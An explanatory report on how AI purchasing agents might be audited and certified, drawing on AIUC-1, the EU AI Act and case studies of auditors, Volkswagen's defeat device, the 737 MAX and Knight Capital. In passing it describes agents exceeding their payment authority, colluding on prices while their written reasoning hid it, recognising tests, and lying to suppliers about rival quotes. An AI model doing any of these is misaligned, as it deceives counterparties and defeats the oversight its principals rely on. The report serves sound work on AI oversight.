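AIUC-1 addresses payments more directly than any other audit in this section. It requires the company to prevent its agent from using tools to take unauthorised actions. AIUC gives the examples of an agent that tries to issue a refund without permission or calls the wrong payment tool. The auditor would look for a list of permitted tools, limits on transactions and a record of every call. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The manufacturer's supplier list and monthly budget fit this requirement well. Its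 sign-off rule requires human approval for sensitive actions, but such approval is only a supplementary control in the standard.

AIUC-1 gives weaker support to the rule against deceiving suppliers. It lists deception among the harmful outputs that a company must prevent and requires outside tests for these every three months, but it is unclear from the description whether the tests include lies told to another firm during a negotiation. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this part of the standard, and advises buyers to ask what the testers did.

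There is no general requirement that an agent get good value. A company can add its own risks to the tests, so the manufacturer could request a test for overpaying, but someone would have to design it. The standard doesn't require testers to establish what an agent is aiming for.

The 5,000 scenarios have to cover everything from data leaks to offensive language, so they test each risk less thoroughly than the total suggests. If 300 of them concerned payments and the agent passed them all, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. If the agent's model changes the day after a quarterly test, the agent could make about 600 payments before the next one. However, AIUC-1 requires companies to test and approve significant changes themselves, so they might find some faults sooner.

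AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as proof of why it acted. It recommends that auditors rely on records of the agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals. This advice fits the pricing experiments, in which reading the agents' reasoning did not reveal how much they were colluding.

### Who has an interest in a pass

The company that wants the certificate chooses which agent to submit and who audits it. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company also has some say over which tools and data the audit covers. Auditors compete for repeat business, which may discourage them from being strict.

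AIUC has an unusual combination of roles, since it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating business, in which an agency earns its fee from the company it is judging. Such fees helped to push ratings too high in the years before the 2008 crash.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. The strength of this incentive to test strictly depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay, and it would be weaker if another insurer carried most of the risk.

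Insurance could still encourage better practice. AIUC's co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass an audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. An insurer with thousands of customers would also learn which certified agents cause losses, although, like the card networks, it would miss losses that nobody reports.

Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, recommend that auditors keep assurance strictly separate from other services. AIUC-1 appears to have less separation than this, since AIUC sells insurance for the agents it tests and certifies. They also want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. At level 3, they would require the money to come from someone other than that company.

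AIUC acknowledges in its submission that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety and that the institution using the agent remains accountable for it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests failed to catch a particular trick, every agent it had certified might be vulnerable to it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a certificate before use. Before putting a system the Act classes as high-risk on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The high-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, but not buying parts for a factory, so the manufacturer's agent would not need an assessment for its ordinary work. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself,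 so an outside examiner might never check even a high-risk agent.

Davis and colleagues find that where the Act calls for audits, it gives little guidance on which parts of a system to examine, who should take part or what they should assess. They also report that only two of its duties apply directly to systems built on general-purpose models. Providers must mark the output as artificially generated and cooperate with the authorities. Neither duty concerns how an agent negotiates or spends money.

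It is also unclear how much a firm can modify such a system before taking on legal duties of its own. A manufacturer that retrained a model on its past negotiations might have taken on those duties without knowing it.

Brundage and colleagues judge that two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers it fully. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An agent that wastes $900 a month falls far below that threshold.

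None of these rules sets a standard for how an agent behaves in a transaction. Ordinary contract, fraud and competition law still applies to the firm that uses the agent, but it mostly takes effect after harm has occurred.

Brundage and colleagues propose ways to strengthen auditing without making it compulsory for everyone. Governments could require audits of the AI developers they buy from, especially in health and defence. They could also set up a body to approve auditing standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. AIUC currently accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

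## Measured studies of auditors and certifiers in other fields

AIUC launched its certificate in 2025, so there is little record yet of how certified agents behave compared with uncertified ones. In a few older kinds of certification, researchers have checked certifiers' verdicts against independent measurements or later events.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat's highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator.

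Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. The rules already looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

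The experiment covered 473 plants. A random draw left about half under the old system and put the other half under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

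Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit for dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59% above it. In 73% of the audits, the reading was between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors had apparently invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

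| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the dust readings suggest that some auditors kept adjusting their numbers. The improvement doesn't seem to come from more honest firms joining the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one.

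Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

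Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because more honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still win them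 customers.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors' pay not to depend on the company being audited. The experiment tested a similar change as only one part of a package, so its results are encouraging but don't justify expecting an 80% fall in false reports from that change alone. It also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of audits in many fields and concludes that companies should ideally neither choose nor pay their auditors. Car owners who can pick an inspector tend to pick a lenient one. Emissions testers with more opportunities to sell other services passed more cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed, because a new auditor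 has fewer ties to the client but also knows less about it.

AIUC's insurance business raises a similar concern, although an emissions tester, unlike an insurer, loses nothing when a dirty car passes.

### A trust seal that attracted the wrong websites

Even an honest auditor can end up with a bad group of certificate holders if the wrong companies apply. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines the seals websites display to reassure visitors. Edelman compared the member lists of two issuers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each form it found, to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed programs the sites offered and scanned for spyware.

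| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the rest. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that had forms or offered downloads, which suggests it was not just because sites with the seal tended to be more complex and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

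BBBOnLine had stricter requirements, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. Only three of the 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate of 2.5%, but the sample is small and the difference isn't statistically significant. Few sites sought the stricter seal, and BBBOnLine later closed it to new applicants.

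TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman had named four sites as bad examples. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, one had appeared on its member list only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* responds that one of the two departed sites had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight.

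TRUSTe's objection to the measure is partly right. Its seal concerned a site's privacy practices, so a site could keep it while sending hundreds of emails a week. But visitors tended to treat the seal as a sign that the site behaved well in general. A supplier could make the same mistake with an agent whose certificate covers only its owner's identity and spending limits.

### How applicants affect a certificate's value

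Certification can suffer from what economists call adverse selection. A dishonest seller may gain more from a certificate than an honest one with loyal customers, so dishonest sellers are more likely to apply.

Take an invented audit that misses 20% of bad agents and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. This would be a better audit than any in AuditBench, where even the most successful tool missed 42% of planted behaviours. If a fraction *b* of applicants are bad, the share of bad agents among those certified is

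0.2*b* / (0.2*b* + 0.95(1 − *b*))

| | 1% of applicants are bad | 10% of applicants are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agents among 10,000 applicants | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bad agents that pass | 20 | 200 |
| Good agents that pass | 9,405 | 8,550 |
| **Bad share of certified agents** | **0.2%** | **2.3%** |

The audit is equally accurate in both columns, but a certificate in the second is about a tenth as reassuring. If 10% of applicants are bad but only 1% of the agents that never apply are, a supplier who insists on a certificate is more than twice as likely to meet a bad agent as one who deals only with uncertified agents. With this audit and that 1% rate, certified agents are more likely to be bad than uncertified ones whenever more than about 4.6% of applicants are bad.

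The audit in this example is still useful, because 10% of applicants are bad but only 2.3% of the agents it certifies are. Edelman's figures therefore don't prove that TRUSTe's checks achieved nothing. TRUSTe's rejection rate doesn't prove that the checks worked well either, because the example's audit rejects 12.5% of applicants in the second column, and the agents it certifies are still more likely to be bad than those that never applied.

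The pool of certified firms can also get worse over time. In January 1998, TRUSTe had 28 members, none untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good name, which then attracted worse ones. The figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that sites behaved the same way as members as they did when SiteAdvisor rated them. Still, a good result among the first firms to certify their agents might not last.

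If certification were compulsory, owners couldn't choose whether to apply. Baxi's design has this advantage, because an agent without a certificate can't hold contracts. But the owner of a bad agent could still choose among certifiers.

### Credit ratings that exceeded the model

Before the financial crisis, issuers of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) could choose which agencies rated them. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it can earn AAA, the best credit rating, even if many of the loans are risky. Issuers want this tranche to be large because investors pay more for AAA debt.

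Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main rating agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. The agency's share was larger in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA tranche.

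The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the worst model results. In the bottom fifth, they raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the AAA share under the model was already 85.3%, there was almost no adjustment. Griffin and Tang found that factors that might have justified a more generous rating, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, didn't explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, so the adjustments don't appear to have corrected errors in the model.

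The agency also applied its own published standard leniently. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the standard's limit on default probability. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had not made the adjustments and had applied the standard as written, the AAA tranches would have received an average rating of BBB, which is much lower.

This doesn't prove that the agency raised ratings to please paying customers, although the customers had ways to apply pressure. They could use the agency's software for free and often knew the likely result before requesting a rating. If they couldn't agree with the agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

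*Rating Shopping or Catering?* supports the idea that competition made rating agencies more lenient, since they adjusted ratings upwards when a competitor used more generous assumptions. It also finds that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. A second certificate might therefore add little if both certifiers are competing for the same customer. But *The Credit Rating Crisis*, which covers downgrades up to January 2008 of CDOs backed by other securities, finds that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded. The two studies use different outcomes and samples, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

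An agent's developer could shop around in a similar way. If a bad agent has a 20% chance of passing each audit and the results are independent, it has about a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. A public register of failed audits would make this harder. Certifiers could also publish the raw test results next to the final grade so outsiders could see any adjustment.

### Random inspections that reduced injuries

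Outside checks can also work well. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee about a study he had done with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. California's workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. The study compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

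Inspected firms afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs, measured by workers' compensation claims. There was some evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales, or made firms more likely to close. But the estimate for sales was imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

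Random selection matters because inspectors often visit after a serious accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad period even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the inspector with some of that fall. Levine gives a similar warning about a voluntary federal safety programme. Firms need a below-average injury rate to join and to remain, so members would look safer even if the programme did nothing. An insurer that compared certified agents with uncertified ones could likewise credit certification with differences that come from which agents qualify.

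Inspectors often make firms record injuries more completely, so a firm's own log can show more injuries after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. The researchers used compensation claims instead to avoid this problem. Certifying agents could have a similar effect. The manufacturer might find more false statements to suppliers simply because it had started logging every message.

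These inspectors enforced the law and could order a firm to fix a hazard, whereas a certificate mostly informs other people. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state. It is good evidence that unpredictable visits by outsiders who can demand repairs may improve safety, but the 9.4% figure has no particular relevance to software.

### Which lessons apply to agents

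Much of this evidence concerns companies' incentives, which are likely to be similar when the product is an AI agent. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool doesn't require any advance in AI research. A card network could do both for the agents it registers, although developers would probably object to losing their choice of auditor.

Rechecks and accuracy bonuses are harder to copy because they need something to measure. In Gujarat, a college could sample the same chimney as the auditor and compare the two readings. How well these methods would work for the manufacturer's agent depends on the rule.

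| Rule | What a second auditor could compare | Likely agreement between honest auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | Payees in the wallet's records with the list | Almost complete |
| Sign-off above $2,000 | Amounts with recorded approvals | Almost complete |
| Never deceive a supplier | Judgments of the same messages and quotes | Partial |
| Seek the best value | Estimates of what the firm should have paid | Low for unusual purchases |

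Rechecks are therefore most reliable for the two rules that software can already enforce, but they could still catch a lazy or dishonest auditor of the honesty rule. A second auditor can run the same tests on an identical copy of the agent, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Suppose the first auditor reports no false statements in 300 negotiations and the second finds 15 in another 300. If the true rate is 5%, an honest auditor would find none in 300 independent tests only about once in five million audits. Either the first auditor invented the result or the two sets of tests differed in some important way.

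But two auditors can agree and both be wrong if the agent recognises their tests. An accuracy bonus would then reward them for making the same mistake and might encourage all auditors to use the same tests.

Organisations run by people also behave differently when they expect a check. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. Surprise visits are one remedy, and the nearest equivalent for the manufacturer's agent is to audit real purchases afterwards. An auditor could pick 40 of the month's 200 purchases at random, read the messages and ask other suppliers what they would have charged. The agent couldn't predict which purchases the auditor would choose.

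## Case reports from cars, aircraft, trading, gambling and smart contracts

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Measurements in ordinary use exposed the scheme, which is one of the best-documented cases of a product that performed well only during its official test. Much of the detail comes from a statement of facts that the Justice Department published with the company's 2017 plea agreement.

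### Volkswagen's test mode

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen supplied most of the evidence for its own certificates. Its applications contained the results of standard tests, a description of the emission controls, and a signed statement that the cars posed no unreasonable risk to health. The rules also required the company to disclose and justify any device that altered the controls while the car was in use.

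In the emissions test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. An instrument measures pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx). The speeds follow a published schedule, so Volkswagen's engineers could program the car to recognise the test. The car met the NOx limit in test mode, but on the road the software weakened the emissions controls, and NOx emissions sometimes rose to 35 times the limit.

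The engineers began this work in 2006, after supervisors realised that they couldn't build a diesel that both met the new limit and attracted enough customers. Some engineers objected. According to the statement, a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the hardware. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check for steering wheel movement, since nobody steers on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in already certified cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

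Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, whereas a language model may acquire evaluation awareness in training without its developer intending it. The effect on a laboratory test is much the same, but Volkswagen's employees knew the cause and could eventually be made to explain it, while a model's developer may be unable to explain the model's behavior.

### The road measurements

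The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the study that exposed the difference. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on highways, in cities and in the hills of California. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, identifies the models and gives the project's budget as about $69,387.

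| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx in the laboratory, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third |
| BMW X5 | At or below it, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The engines were warm during the road tests, which should have lowered emissions, so cold starts can't explain the difference.

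Thompson and colleagues warn that results from three cars don't necessarily apply to others. The measurements also couldn't show why the cars polluted more on the road than in the test. The BMW exceeded the limit on hills, and a large gap can have causes other than cheating. The study gave regulators a reason to ask questions, but they didn't get a true answer for another year and a half.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. They gave California's regulator several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults, and proposed repairs that didn't address the cause. In March 2015, the regulator approved the 2016 models with Volkswagen's larger diesel engine. The earlier results had prompted it to ask whether those cars had the same problem, but it relied on the answer from employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, who falsely said they didn't.

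The regulators then threatened to withhold certificates for other 2016 models. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer. The company admitted the cheating about two weeks later. The threat to withhold new certificates seems to have been more effective than repeated questions about cars that were already certified.

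The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion. Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor for three years.

### What changed in emissions testing

Within days of publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The European Union made broader changes, which the European Court of Auditors describes in *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Before the scandal, a national authority approved a prototype, which accredited testers could examine at the manufacturer's own premises. The approval was valid in every member state.

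The new rules added a road test for NOx and compulsory checks of cars already in use. The European Commission can now review the work of national authorities, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties. Independent third parties may also run emissions tests, though the cost could discourage them. JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, reports that the road test became part of EU approval in 2017 and compulsory for all new vehicles in September 2019.

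The road test has weaknesses too. Its temporary NOx limit was 168 milligrams per kilometre, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. The European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers could optimise cars for the new test while emissions stay high outside its boundaries, such as at speeds or temperatures it doesn't cover, and suggests testing cars in use beyond those boundaries.

Test results can differ widely from real use, as they did for carbon dioxide emissions from cars. Between 2001 and 2016, official laboratory values for new cars in Europe fell by almost 31%, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9%. A buyer who relied on the official figures would have greatly overestimated the improvement, whether or not any manufacturer cheated.

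The researchers who tested the Volkswagens didn't need the company's cooperation, because anyone can attach an instrument to an exhaust pipe. Raji and colleagues note that work by academics and non-profits doesn't conventionally count as an audit, though these outsiders have been critical in exposing weaknesses in AI systems.

Outsiders could sometimes test a purchasing agent's honesty in a similar way. Suppose the manufacturer has only three approved suppliers of bearings, and its agent tells each of them that one of the other two has quoted less for the same order. The statement to the cheapest supplier must be false. No supplier could detect this alone, but an independent auditor with all three sets of messages could. The auditor would have to keep the quotes confidential, because suppliers who saw each other's quotes might use them to fix prices.

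### The Boeing 737 MAX

Volkswagen hid a known defect from its regulator. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator approved a system that it did not understand well enough.

Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Investigators focused on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS because the size and position of the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and the company wanted it to feel like earlier 737s. DW reports that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on false readings from a single faulty sensor.

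The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, but some Boeing employees had authority to approve their own company's design changes on the FAA's behalf. The FAA later asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification. The panel had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, plus an independent chairman. It published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

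AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". But the oversight was inadequate. Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports that the FAA had too few specialists on the project, and that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge properly how Boeing proposed to certify it.

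Part of the difficulty was that Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then modified it during development to act at low speeds as well. The panel says this turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and asks whether poor communication kept people from considering the consequences. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. An FAA specialist who read about only one part of the system might have found nothing alarming.

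### A rule about changed products

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, comply with the regulations. It does not have to reassess the rest of the aircraft, and some older requirements can continue to apply.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this rule, which worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects, with interactions between systems and with the demands on pilots. The panel recommended that certifiers evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew and maintenance staff. It also warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every regulation doesn't necessarily make them safe, because no set of rules anticipates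 every situation.

AIUC's preference for retesting only what a change affects relies on similar reasoning, and it requires someone to know which parts are affected. With a higher sign-off limit, for example, the purchasing agent could close larger deals alone, perhaps with suppliers it had never dealt with, and larger discounts might make it more likely to bluff. An auditor who retested only the payment controls would miss these effects. A short test of the whole agent after each important change would reduce this risk, though it couldn't rule out every bad interaction.

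The panel also questioned the standards for how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a failure. A fault can set off several alarms at once and startle a crew that has never encountered it in training. The manufacturer's sign-off rule similarly relies on the finance director to notice a bad order. A certifier that counts her approval as a safeguard should test how well she spots one among many routine orders.

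Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual to give pilots instructions for the failure. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. It later appointed an independent board of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate Boeing's redesign, and allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' staff who act on the agency's behalf.

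### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading programs are a closer comparison for purchasing agents, because they commit money without a person approving each order. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital made unwanted share trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describes how the failure happened. Knight's program took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought for each order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg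 still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused its activation flag, the setting that determined which code ran. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

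Knight turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Other investors were affected too, because prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to repair the program while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

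Hardware attestation could have detected the original mistake. If each server had reported a hash of its software, one hash would have differed from the other seven. Attestation would have been less useful in 2005, when Knight itself changed the code without understanding the consequences.

A spending cap could have limited the damage whatever the cause. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. If they had built up at a steady rate, the account would have reached $2 million in about a second.

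### Limits on what a trading program can do

Knight was already supposed to have such a control. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and the main requirements took effect in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to:

- prevent orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit
- reject erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an implausible size or price

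The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Knight's certificate shows how little such a signature may establish. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements, largely by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, instead of certifying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed the controls were adequate. Five months later, the firm lost $460 million because it had no control for such a malfunction.

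An earlier accident at Knight, in October 2011, could have prompted a better review. The firm mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but didn't ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. A firm could repeat this mistake if it responds to each agent failure by adding one line to the agent's instructions.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss. Knight had to absorb that loss itself, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, but this had not been enough.

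The European Union has required more testing since January 2018. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially updating it. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also be able to cancel all of its outstanding orders immediately, usually called a kill switch function. It must assess its systems once a year, partly by stress-testing them at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The firm does this testing itself, and no regulator has to approve each algorithm first.

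A kill switch would have helped Knight, whose staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty program. But a kill switch works only as fast as the person or software that uses it. At Knight's average rate of loss, the firm would still have lost about $50 million if a manager had taken five minutes to decide. Automatic limits on orders are therefore the more important protection.

Both sets of rules mainly restrict what a program can do to the market and to the firm's capital. Neither requires anyone to certify that the program has a wise strategy or pursues its owner's interests. Laws against market manipulation apply separately to the firm and its traders. Restricting what a program can do suits the purchasing agent's supplier list, sign-off rule and budget, but not its rules on honesty and value.

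### Approved code in casino machines

Slot machine regulators certify a specific version of the software. Before a new machine may operate in Nevada, the manufacturer submits it for examination, usually to a registered private laboratory that the manufacturer pays, and the regulator must then approve it. An inspector can later visit a casino, compute a hash of the program in a machine and compare it with the hash of the approved version.

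This works well because regulators can state in full how a slot machine should behave. Take an invented machine with three reels, each with 20 equally likely positions. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible results, and the maker lists the payout for each:

| Result | Combinations | Payout per coin bet | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Three bells | 27 | 100 | 2,700 |
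| Three cherries | 125 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Anything else | 7,847 | 0 | 0 |
| **All results** | **8,000** | | **7,200** |

On average, the machine pays back 7,200 / 8,000 = 90% of the money bet. Nevada requires a theoretical return of at least 75%, so this machine passes. The laboratory can prove this from the table without watching anyone play. It also checks statistically whether the program selects results randomly, by comparing how often each result occurs with how often it should.

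Checking only the takings would be a much weaker test. Because the invented jackpot is large and rare, an honest machine would typically have paid back between about 85% and 95% of the money staked, even after a million plays. An inspector could therefore easily miss a change in the payback rate from 90% to 88%, but checking the program's hash would reveal any change to the program at once.

The purchasing agent has no such table, because its inputs are emails in ordinary language and nobody can list the right answer to each. A hash could still identify the approved model and instructions, but an examiner can only sample their behaviour, whereas the laboratory can calculate every result of the slot machine.

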